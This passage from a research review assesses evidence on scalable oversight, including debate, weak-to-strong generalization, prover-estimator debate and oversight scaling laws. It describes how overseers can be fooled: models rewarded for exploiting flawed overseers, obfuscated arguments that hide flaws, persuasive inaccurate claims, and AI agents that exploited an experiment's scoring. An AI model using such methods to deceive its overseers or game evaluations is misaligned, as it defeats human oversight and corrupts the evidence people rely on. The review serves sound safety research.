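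The failures with human writers deserve more weight. None of the later experiments described here showed that arguments help judges who also have the story and both sides' quotes. The two-turn experiment is also the only one in this group in which researchers fixed the suspected faults while keeping the task and baseline much the same. Its failure makes the original one harder to dismiss, though longer debates or better-trained judges might still help.

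Later experiments have only partly replicated the mixed results on tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge. Debate now has clear successes on programming, logic and mathematics, against stricter baselines than a consultant who must lie half the time. But it did not improve results for two of the five model pairs, and several of Carro's model judges would have scored better by keeping their first answers.

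An untrained judge is the best-supported excuse for a failed debate experiment, but it has been tested the least. Training the judge seems to account for most of the improvement in Radhakrishnan's experiment. In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues trained only the debaters, and the frozen judge appeared to hold them back. The critic improved slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, although further tests showed that the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They suspected that the judge changed its verdict too rarely, or that its verdicts were too noisy, for the critic to learn from. If they are right, training both the debaters and the judge on a task with no hidden information should produce a larger gain than training the debaters alone.

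## Whether successes have causes that disappear with stronger models

The debate experiments give some idea of how often poor execution hides a benefit, but not of how often an unsound method passes. An unsound method may really help today because people still know things the model doesn't, or because the model isn't trying to exploit their mistakes. If a stronger model removes that advantage, the method will stop helping.

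### Answering what you know and copying the rest

Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants in their 2022 sandwiching experiment beat the model on MMLU partly by cross-examining it and asking it for specific facts.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a pattern that doesn't fit this explanation well. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They did best when they sent none. They were also less likely to be right if they had reset the conversation, a way to check whether the model gives the same answer twice. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones.

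The reanalysis suggests that people simply answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. They could then beat both the model's score and their own unassisted scores without catching any of the model's mistakes.

The transcripts don't prove this, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more errors whatever strategy people used. But a rough calculation shows that the strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose participants knew 43% of the answers and guessed among the four options on the rest. They would score about 57% unassisted, as they did. If they copied the model whenever they didn't know, and its direct answers were right 57.2% of the time, they would score about 76%, close to their actual score of 75.4%.

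The match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that people can always tell whether they know an answer, and that the model does equally well on the questions they know and the ones they don't. The model probably did worse on questions that people found hard, which would lower the 76%.

With this strategy, people beat the model only on questions that they know and it gets wrong. The same calculation shows what would happen with better models:

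| Model's accuracy (%) | Assisted people (%) | Gain over unassisted people (points) | Gain over the model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 76 | 18 | 18 |
| 90 | 94 | 37 | 4 |
| 99 | 99 | 42 | 0.4 |

People's contribution almost disappears, even though the gain over unassisted people more than doubles. Oversight would therefore seem increasingly successful if unassisted people were the only baseline. Even the four-point gain over a model with 90% accuracy is optimistic, because such a model's remaining errors would mostly be on questions that people can't answer either.

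This account doesn't fit the experiment's other task, QuALITY. Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy on it. They point out that people who had no time to read the whole story would rarely know the answer already, so the strategy would have been of little use. The same rough calculation gives a score of about 72%, below the 76.8% participants scored. Participants must have improved their accuracy in another way, perhaps by checking the model's claims against parts of the story. That is closer to real oversight, but we don't know whether it would work with a stronger model or a much longer text.

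### Removing what people already know

If people's own knowledge produced the gain on MMLU, the gain should disappear on questions that few of them can answer. Recchia and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment with 192 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each person answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Their first guesses were right only 55% of the time.

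Participants then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 after reading advice based on the strategies that had seemed to work in 2022. The researchers chose each person's four questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three. Anyone who always copied the model's answers would score 75%. Before they began, half of the participants also read a one-turn debate in which the model argued for both answers.

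People who didn't see these arguments scored 69%, significantly worse than the 75% the model scored alone. People who saw them scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. So the advantage over the model did disappear. This supports the account of MMLU but isn't a clean test of it, because the researchers also changed the model, the participants and the type of question.

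Even the cases where people overruled the model are less encouraging than they look. The extended version of the paper examines 72 conversations in which people gave the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions works on a confused model, but probably not on one that lies competently or is consistently wrong.

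The researchers also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions. The best result, from imitating a participant who had held unusually long conversations, raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. This is likely to be partly luck, since it was the best of 192 results. Recchia and colleagues think the long conversations mainly gave the model more chance to reconsider, much as asking it to reason step by step would. If they are right, the improvement came from better elicitation, and a model that already reasons carefully before answering would gain much less from this kind of questioning.

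### Giving people time to check

In their main study, Recchia and colleagues gave people a better chance to catch the model's errors. They recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each answer, then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without other AI systems. Half the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

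The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. They calculated that 106 people would give them a 90% chance of detecting a gain of about eight percentage points, or four more right answers out of 48.

People with the extra guidance scored 73% and people without it scored 74% (p = 0.19). The two other main measures, which used the probabilities people gave to the right answer, also showed no significant difference. From the published averages and spreads, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from three points worse to one point better. The study was therefore large enough to show that an eight-point gain on these questions is very unlikely. The result is weaker evidence about other questions, especially as GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the 48.

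The guidance significantly lowered accuracy among the first 67 participants, from 74% to 72%. It made no detectable difference for the remaining 39, who earned a bonus for each right answer and were told more clearly that they could take longer. The researchers had not planned to analyse the two groups separately, so the difference between them is only suggestive.

Poor guidance probably contributed to the null result. Experts in law, medicine and language reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. But people also made poor use of their research, which left them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many showed confirmation bias, treating a failure to find contradictory evidence as support for the answer. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to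 was that AI was correct."

The study would have looked like a success if it had compared people's first guesses with their final ones. Across both groups, the odds that people gave to the right answer roughly tripled. Yet they could have scored 75% by copying GPT-4 and skipping the research. Ten other people, who did the research without seeing any AI answers, also scored 73% on average. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people in the main study. The researchers did not assign people to this small group at random, but its results suggest that some people can do this research well and that seeing the model's answer doesn't necessarily help them.

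Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple protocols and settings, so their null results provide only limited evidence about scalable oversight in general. They didn't test debates with several turns, and all their questions had two options. Confirmation bias might also be weaker with expert judges or answers that are easier to check. These are good reasons not to treat the study as strong evidence against debate. The reanalysis matters more widely because researchers had cited the 2022 success as evidence that people could already supervise a model that knew more than they did.

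### Learning from a weaker teacher

In weak-to-strong generalization, the overseer gets no help. Developers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and hope it will outperform the weaker model. This could work because the strong model may already have the knowledge it needs from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The weaker model's answers then only need to indicate which task to perform.

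Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on the right answers to part of a task and had it label new examples. They trained a large model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained another copy of the large model on the right answers to estimate the best it could do.

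Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on the right answers 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it matches the copy. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) and other later papers use the same design and measure.

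Students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, the typical PGR was about 0.25, and it rose to nearly 0.8 when the researchers reinforced the student's own confident answers. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the weakest teachers and could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were closer in size.

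The students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, with a PGR of about 0.1. This task is the most relevant of the three to current oversight methods because RLHF depends on this kind of prediction. Burns and colleagues found their results encouraging overall, but concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

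#### Two reasons the test may be too easy

Burns and colleagues warned that pretraining might have made success artificially easy. The GPT-4 models' pretraining data probably included simple science questions like those in one of the tests, along with people's answers. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might not appear in human text, and a weak teacher might find it much harder to draw out.

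The researchers also showed that a student can improve without having seen the answers in pretraining. They used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to teach vision models pretrained without labels, and the students still did much better than AlexNet. But *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that PGR on this vision test fell steadily as the gap between the teacher and the student's best performance widened. PGR also fell on chess puzzles as the student grew, but it rose on the language questions. We therefore can't assume that a wider gap will always make the method fail, or that success across a narrow gap will continue as the gap widens.

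The other warning was that future models may copy their supervisors' mistakes more readily. In the OpenAI experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. This may not hold for future models, because the students had no particular practice at predicting what small models would say. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, because they learn from so much human writing. A model trained on human judgments might then learn to give the answer its overseer would give, even when it could give a more accurate one.

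Some copying was already visible. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have given a PGR 15 percentage points higher than at the end. But the researchers could find that moment only by checking against the correct answers.

The same experiments tested the plan of using each generation of models to supervise the next. Passing the labels through a chain of intermediate models helped on chess puzzles, where supervision worked better across small capability gaps than large ones. In early trials, it helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all on predicting people's preferences. So success on one task may not carry over even to other present-day tasks.

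#### What later work found

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that scores 60% could learn from a teacher that scores 70% and end up at 75%. It looks for the explanation in complementary knowledge, the things that one model knows and the other doesn't. Something similar may have happened when people answered MMLU questions. A gain that depends on what only the teacher knows will shrink as students come to know everything their teachers do, but the gain could last if the teacher only draws out what the student already knows.

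*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses a mathematical model in which the student brings a difficult general skill from pretraining and the teacher adds an easier, specialized one. Too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the difficult skill. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against excessive training, and finds that the teacher must generalize well and have confidence that matches its accuracy. People may not meet these conditions when they supervise systems that know far more than they do. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) considers a more realistic case in which the material is unfamiliar to the teacher as well as difficult, which makes the teacher's labels even less reliable.

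The highest recovery came when AI agents did the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a 2026 experiment in which two people spent seven days improving existing methods for a pair of small models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97.

That figure would suggest that weak supervision was nearly as good as having the right answers. But according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results "vanished in production". One possible reason is that the agents had fitted their methods to the test. They had access to an evaluation server, and after hundreds of hours of attempts, some methods will score well for reasons specific to the models and data used. In its technical account, Anthropic acknowledges that the agents exploited the scoring in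 ways the researchers had not expected, and calls for metrics that agents can improve without overfitting.

### Rewarding a model for exploiting its overseer

A model may fail to exploit its overseer's mistakes only because it never happened to discover how. A stronger model, or a different training run, might find a way. One way to test for this is to reward the model for fooling the overseer during the experiment and see whether the protocol still works.

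Researchers tried this with a simplified version of the word game Codenames. A small language model, Llama 2 7B, saw six good words and four bad ones and gave a one-word clue. A program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue until it hit a bad one. The true score was the number of good words guessed before the bad one.

The overseer was another program that estimated the score. It could be given deliberate flaws, such as being lazy and not looking through all the good words, or being negligent and ignoring some of the bad ones. In the simplest protocol, the overseer worked out the score alone. In consultancy, the model named the good words it was aiming for, so the overseer only had to compare those with the bad words. In the critique protocol, a second model pointed out bad words that might spoil the clue, and the overseer only had to check those claims.

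The researchers trained the model with the following reward:

*R* = *O* + α(*O* − *F*)

Here *O* is the reward from the flawed overseer, *F* is the reward that a flawless one would give, and α sets how much the model gains from the difference. If α is 0.5, a clue that deserves 3 and receives 3 earns the model 3, while a clue that deserves 1 but fools the overseer into giving 3 earns it 4. If the overseer makes no mistakes, *O* equals *F* and the extra incentive disappears.

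Under the simplest protocol, the researchers used an overseer that ignored one of the four bad words. With α at 0.375, the model's true score fell by about 0.65 words, but the overseer's estimate fell by only about 0.05, so the estimate alone would not have revealed most of the drop. With a flawless overseer, the model reached about 3.3 words.

Consultancy was much harder to exploit. The researchers had to use an overseer that ignored two of the bad words and raise α to 0.75, and the true score still fell by only about 0.3. The critique protocol eliminated the problem of ignored words because the critic pointed them out. This followed from how the researchers had programmed the overseer, so it doesn't show that critics would do the same for careless people. Neither protocol helped an overseer that misjudged how similar two words were. People who share a mistaken way of judging arguments could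 have the same problem, however well AI systems present the arguments.

A success under this kind of pressure is more informative because an unsound protocol is less likely to achieve it. In the earlier example, sound methods passed 95% of the time and unsound ones 60%, so a success raised the probability that a method was sound from 50% to 61%. If the added pressure lowered those pass rates to 85% and 20%, a success would raise it to 81%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the pressure can be worth adding even if it makes some sound methods fail.

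How much we learn also depends on how good the model is at finding exploits. In the Codenames experiment, a simple search program that tried many clues and kept the one with the highest reward exploited the overseer more than the trained model did under similar pressure. The researchers weren't sure why, but they suspected the program was exploiting random quirks in how the guesser measured similarity. Either way, the trained model had not found every exploit, so a protocol that withstands a small model's attempts could still fail against a stronger one.

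### How to tell whether a success will last

Researchers should first check whether a protocol beats simply copying the best answers they can get from the model. They should also compare it with a mixed strategy, in which people keep the answers they are confident of and copy the model on the rest. If participants record an answer and a confidence level before they see any AI output, researchers can calculate this second baseline without another experiment. If the protocol doesn't beat it, there is no clear evidence that people can evaluate the model's claims. Researchers should also report accuracy separately for the questions the model gets wrong, since copying can never help there.

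Recchia and colleagues suggest testing for confirmation bias by showing judges the model's usual answer before the protocol begins. Overseers in real use will often know or be able to guess that answer, so a debate that works only on judges with no prior opinion might not work on them.

Researchers studying weak-to-strong training can set aside some models and tasks until they have chosen a method. Burns and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and about half of their language tasks. They also proposed having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise today's strongest models, which would show whether those models copy human mistakes more readily than a small model's. They wanted to know whether a system trained to predict people's preferences would still be accurate after another model had learned to maximize its approval.

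If researchers reward a model for fooling its overseer, they should report how strong the incentive was and how capable the model was. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* offers a common measure, the agent score difference, of how much a protocol favours honesty. If someone expects a result to generalize, the Codenames researchers would also ask them to explain which of the overseer's weaknesses the protocol makes up for and why it would do so in real use.

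Researchers should repeat a successful experiment with both stronger models and harder questions, because changing only the models can be misleading. In the debate games that Engels and colleagues studied, stronger judges won more often, but the questions did not get harder. Recchia and colleagues point out that those judges may have known more of the answers without being better at evaluating debates.

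A smaller gain in accuracy over simply accepting the model's answers isn't always a bad sign, because there is little to correct when the model is nearly always right. Suppose people improve on a model's accuracy by ten percentage points when it is wrong 30% of the time, and by two points when it is wrong 6% of the time. In both cases they remove a third of its errors. If the questions stayed the same, they may have done so only because they still knew some answers that the model didn't. The result would be much better evidence that the protocol works with stronger models if the questions had become too hard for people to answer alone.

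## Whether the cause of a failure persists in stronger systems

When a protocol fails and nobody knows why, readers have to guess whether the cause would persist in the target setting. Suppose someone who starts at even odds that the protocol would work there sees a null result, and thinks there is a 60% chance that weak debaters caused it and a 40% chance that a lasting obstacle did. With the figures from the earlier examples, their belief stays at 50% if weak debaters were the cause and falls to about 17% if the obstacle was. Without knowing the cause, they have to use the weighted average, about 37%. Finding the cause would raise their belief by 13 points or lower it by 20, even if no new debates were run.

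### What greater capability does to a cause

Greater capability should fix poor debating. In 2023, GPT-4 quoted too little of the story and repeated itself, but later models argued much better. We therefore learn little about the target setting from a failure caused by poor debating.

However, better debaters don't change the limits of human judgement. A person prone to confirmation bias will probably remain so no matter how capable the model is, though training judges or giving them more time might help. A model judge can improve too, but developers then need a reason to trust it.

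Persuasive false arguments should become a bigger problem as systems improve. A stronger consultant can make a more convincing case for a wrong answer, and the judge hears from no one who could expose it. A protocol that fails for this reason today will probably fail more often later, unless the improvement helps the honest side at least as much.

All three causes can produce the same score, but researchers can often separate them by changing the strength of one participant at a time. If judges become more accurate when only the honest debater improves, that debater's weakness was part of the problem. If a stronger dishonest debater makes judges less accurate, the protocol is vulnerable to persuasion.

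At OpenAI, Beth Barnes looked for vulnerabilities in debate protocols by having people play the debaters and try to win by any means the rules allowed. Filan (2021), who interviewed her for his podcast AXRP, suggested that if people can break a protocol, AI systems definitely can. He then asked how anyone could become confident in a protocol that people had failed to break. Barnes thought strong assurance was unlikely, but hoped for principled arguments that the rules excluded whole classes of dishonest strategy.

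This is a good reason to give failures more weight than successes, but it assumes that AI debaters would debate under the same rules. Barnes pointed out that developers can save a copy of an AI debater and question the copy later without showing it the rest of the debate. This makes it harder for the debater to change its story halfway through. Developers can't copy a person, so a protocol that fails with human debaters might work better with AI.

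### A flaw that neither side can find

The obfuscated arguments problem came out of experiments that Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* in 2020. In these experiments, people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics than they did. To preserve this gap in expertise, Barnes and Christiano chose judges who reasoned carefully but had got at least one easy physics question wrong.

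Early debates failed for several reasons, including evasive and ambiguous answers. The researchers changed the rules to deal with these, for example by making debaters state their claims explicitly and argue about one at a time. One problem survived the changes:

1. A dishonest debater defends a wrong answer with a long argument in which every step looks plausible.
2. The honest debater knows that the answer is wrong, so at least one step must be wrong too, but cannot tell which.
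3. The honest debater challenges one part of the argument. The dishonest debater divides that part into smaller steps, and again no error stands out.
4. The debate eventually reaches a step that the judge can check. That step is almost certainly correct, so the judge has no reason to reject the answer.

If an argument has 100 steps and one of them is wrong, an honest debater who must guess which one will find the error, on average, in only one of 100 debates.

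The judge can't reject arguments for being long, because honest ones may also be long. A dishonest opponent can always claim that an honest argument contains a flaw somewhere, and this doubt can be reasonable. If each of 100 steps independently had a 99% chance of being right, there would be only about a 37% chance that all of them were right.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no factor below some cut-off and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number, which nobody knows how to do quickly.

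They didn't expect this example to defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it, so failing to name a factor proves nothing. But they found no comparable way to tell honest from dishonest arguments in their physics debates. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying.

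#### Why more skill need not help

Earlier proofs had suggested that debate could settle questions whose full justification was far too long to write out. The judge would need to see only one path through the argument, because the opponent would lead the debate to any flaw. But the proofs assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited resources, we can essentially trust only the conclusions those resources are enough to verify.

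A stronger honest debater would find flaws that people miss today, but its opponent is usually another copy of the same model, which would also be better at hiding flaws in its own arguments. Greater capability solves the problem only if models improve faster at finding flaws than at hiding them. Cryptography shows that this need not happen, since faster computers let people break old codes but also use longer keys.

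An important exception is an argument whose conclusion would fail only if many of its parts were wrong. Checking parts at random would quickly expose a bad argument of this kind. The problem is most serious for long arguments whose conclusions could fail because of a few errors.

There is good evidence of what causes the problem but poor evidence of how often it occurs. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what she had done. The researchers showed that skilled people could construct these arguments on purpose, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other physics experts could find the flaws. The human debates also didn't show how often trained models would argue this way. The failure is therefore strong evidence that the protocol is vulnerable, but weaker evidence that it would usually fail.

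### Making the prover find the mistake

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make debaters write out the whole argument. But one of debate's main attractions is that it might settle questions whose full arguments are too long to write.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes another solution, in which the honest critic no longer has to find the flaw. A prover answers a question and divides the argument for it into a few subclaims. An estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover chooses one to examine further and says whether the estimate was too high, too low or about right. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

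The prover earns rewards for exposing inconsistent estimates. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 90% chance of being true, but its later estimates for the parts of that claim imply only 60%. A prover who said 90% was too high gains in proportion to the 30-point difference, and one who said it was too low loses the same amount. Rewards grow from round to round, so an honest prover can make up for earlier losses once an inconsistency appears.

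Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably choose a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to at most about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing. The estimator can still reject the overall answer, since its estimates are consistent with exactly one subclaim being false.

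Brown-Cohen and colleagues compared this to reviewing code. A reviewer who can't find a bug can still say where bugs are likely and ask for tests. The programmer must then show that the code works.

#### The assumptions

The protocol can reliably reward an honest prover only if the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim that might come up and the argument is stable. In a stable argument, small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related.

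For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that ρ is 4 in this case. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim that most studies support the drug has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

A proof with 100 essential steps is much less stable. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors never coincide, the chance that some step is wrong is 100%. So ρ is 100, and the protocol may reject such a proof even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that computers could check mathematical proofs, and debate could be used for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

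An honest estimator can avoid losing, on average, to a dishonest prover even without a stable argument. Unstable arguments therefore make the protocol less useful but not less safe. This is a sensible way for an oversight protocol to fail, though developers might be tempted to abandon a protocol that rejected too many good answers.

#### What remains unproven

The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists and needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. But nobody could build one using the proof's method, because every step requires the true answers, so training would have to find an estimator some other way. The upper limit on the computing power the estimator needs also grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim, so each argument can have only a few subclaims at a time.

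The guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, so the judge could still be wrong about a particular one. It also relies on human judgement in the last round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that future protocols should address systematic human errors. They left open how to adapt their ideas for training experiments with language models.

Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the original main theorem's definition of stability, and the July 2026 version contains the new proof. The error shows that mathematical arguments for oversight need checking as much as experiments do, though it doesn't count against the corrected theorem.

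One reader who admired the mathematics thought it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods like debate. That seems right until researchers know how often useful arguments are stable and whether training can produce good estimators. The 2020 failure is still strong evidence against protocols in which the critic must locate the flaw, but it is weaker evidence against debate in general, because knowing the cause gave researchers a specific problem to design around.

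### Reasons that debaters cannot give

Prover-estimator debate still requires the honest side to divide its reasons into claims. In the comments on Bowman's post, Barnes described debates about implied meaning in stories where people often could not do this, partly because they didn't always know what in the text had persuaded them. Their opinions also rested on prior expectations about what such a text would mean, which they couldn't justify in a debate.

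Barnes and her colleagues concluded that debate would not work robustly on such questions. Christiano thought the questions in Bowman's experiments produced clearer failures. Those questions had agreed answers, so a wrong verdict was plainly a mistake. When experts disagree about what a passage implies, it is harder to say that the protocol has failed.

Models may have similar trouble with what they learn from large amounts of data. Barnes gave Filan the example of a rule of thumb that had worked in every case a model had seen. The model might be right to rely on it, but a judge could confirm this only by going through all the cases, which would take too long to do in every debate.

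Greater capability could make this problem better or worse. A stronger model might recognize more patterns that it can't explain, and so reach more correct conclusions that it can't defend in a debate. But it might also be much better than people at finding evidence for its impressions, such as other passages where the same phrase has the same meaning. The human debaters' failure doesn't show which effect would be larger, so it is weaker evidence about the target setting than the obfuscated arguments problem is.

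### Measuring how quickly oversight gets harder

Researchers who cannot identify the cause of a failure can still measure whether the failure gets worse as the capability gap widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* does this with four games and up to 14 language models. Each model played against models of many strengths, both as the overseer and as the system trying to defeat oversight. Engels and colleagues used the results to give each model an Elo score for each role.

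If the overseer's score is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of success is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal scores give the overseer a 50% chance, and a 200-point lead gives it about 76%.

The researchers then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They fitted lines showing how much each role's score rose with general ability, and used the lines to estimate the overseer's chance of success at different capability gaps.

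For chains in which each model oversees the next, they multiplied the steps' chances of success and chose the number of steps that gave the best result. These were their estimates for a total gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Role that gained more from general ability | Estimated success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | Overseer | 13.5 |
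| Debate | Choose the right answer after a debate | Overseer | 51.7 |
| Backdoor code | Detect hidden behaviour in a program | Opponent | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a simulation | Overseer | 9.4 |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but a judge who guesses between two answers is right 50% of the time, so almost all the benefit of oversight has disappeared. The paper says that random players almost never win the other games.

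#### What a trend adds

A protocol that does better than another today may do worse later. Suppose one succeeds 80% of the time at a gap of 100 points, 70% at 200 and 60% at 300, while another succeeds 65% of the time at all three. A single test at the narrowest gap would favour the first protocol, but tests at all three gaps suggest that the second would be better at 400.

Separate lines for the two roles also provide some evidence about the cause. In the debate game, judges' scores rose with general ability while debaters' scores stayed roughly flat. In the backdoor game, the opponent gained more than the overseer, mainly because stronger opponents wrote more programs that met the game's technical requirements. Programs that met them were no more likely to escape detection when they came from stronger models. The opponent's gains might therefore level off once every model can meet the requirements,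 which could not be predicted from the overall success rate alone.

Overseers that improve faster than their opponents won't necessarily succeed. In the wargame, overseers improved with general ability while their opponents hardly did, yet the estimated success rate was the lowest of the four games. The overseers evidently started too far behind for their faster improvement to close the gap.

#### How far the games represent oversight

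The strongest and weakest models in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* were only 274 points apart, so the researchers never tested a 400-point gap. They had to assume that the fitted lines continued beyond the tested range and that errors at different steps in a chain were independent. Two overseers in a real chain might share a blind spot, and adding a step would then help less than calculated.

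The debate trend is also based on only 20 questions from each of four sets, and on one of those sets judges hardly improved as their general ability rose.

All the games simplify oversight. Debate most resembles a protocol that developers might use in training, whereas Mafia is a party game that tests whether players can spot a liar. The backdoors were simpler than real attacks, and in the wargame another model narrated the events and decided whether the AI had escaped. A model that plays an escaping AI well might be unable to carry out its plan in reality. Researchers also told the models to deceive instead of training them to.

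So the four percentages shouldn't serve as estimates of how often oversight would work in practice. The method is more useful, because researchers could apply it to trained debaters and use harder questions as the models improve. If a protocol's success rate fell steadily under those conditions, that would be a much more serious problem than a single failed test.

### Whether persuasive AI will undo earlier successes

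The judges in the debate game were models, so their abilities could improve along with the debaters'. Human judges won't improve at the same rate, and AI systems have become very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. In most conversations, people rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with one persuader.

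The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and could earn large bonuses. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after extensive coaching that included practice against the AI, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

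This is a reason to doubt that some earlier successes will last. Michael's judges did well in 2023 against skilled human debaters, but today's models can be more persuasive than some of the best debaters in the world. A judge who could resist the best human case for a wrong answer might be persuaded by the best AI case.

The persuasion study didn't test this directly. Its policy questions had no answer key, so a change of opinion was not necessarily a mistake. The persuader also had no opponent, which makes the study much more like consultancy than debate.

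Some of its findings are still worrying for oversight. People were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the partner's claims were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with changes in opinion. These are correlations, so they don't show how often AI could talk a careful judge out of a right answer, but they suggest that people who hear only one side may not notice when it is wrong.

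Five to ten months later, the AI's average persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is less reassuring for oversight than for politics, because a judge usually gives a verdict right after hearing the arguments. Training on that verdict would reward the model even if the judge later had doubts.

#### Persuasion with an opponent

Debate's success depends on whether the honest side remains more persuasive than the dishonest side. Suppose a judge starts at even odds, the honest argument multiplies the odds of the right answer by nine, and the dishonest argument divides them by three. The odds become 3 to 1, so the judge gives the right answer a 75% probability.

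If both debaters become twice as persuasive on the log-odds scale, the honest argument multiplies the odds by 81 and the dishonest one divides them by nine. The odds then favor the honest debater 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If only the dishonest debater improves, the odds return to 1 to 1. Greater persuasiveness can make debate better or worse, depending on which debaters improve.

Khan found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, which fits the case where both sides improve and the truth keeps an advantage. Barnes told Filan that debate first interested her because it seemed a reasonable version of the best we can expect. She thought that if people don't slightly favour the truth even when the two sides are equally matched, we are in serious trouble whatever protocol we use.

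An opponent may not be enough if one side can make false claims faster than the other can answer them. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. It averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the elite debaters. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

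Debate protocols can impose the same limits on both sides. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a word limit also stopped the critic from winning with longer and longer objections. A failure caused by volume is therefore easier to fix than one caused by an obfuscated argument, which can defeat the honest side even if every message is short. But people can still be persuaded under such limits, since the restricted AI did as well as the coached debaters.

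The persuasion study should lower our confidence in consultancy more than in debate. To learn what the study means for debate, researchers could give human judges questions with known answers and have AI systems of several strengths argue for right and wrong answers, both alone and against an equal opponent. If judges became less accurate in debate as both sides grew stronger, earlier successes with weaker debaters would be poor evidence that debate will keep working.
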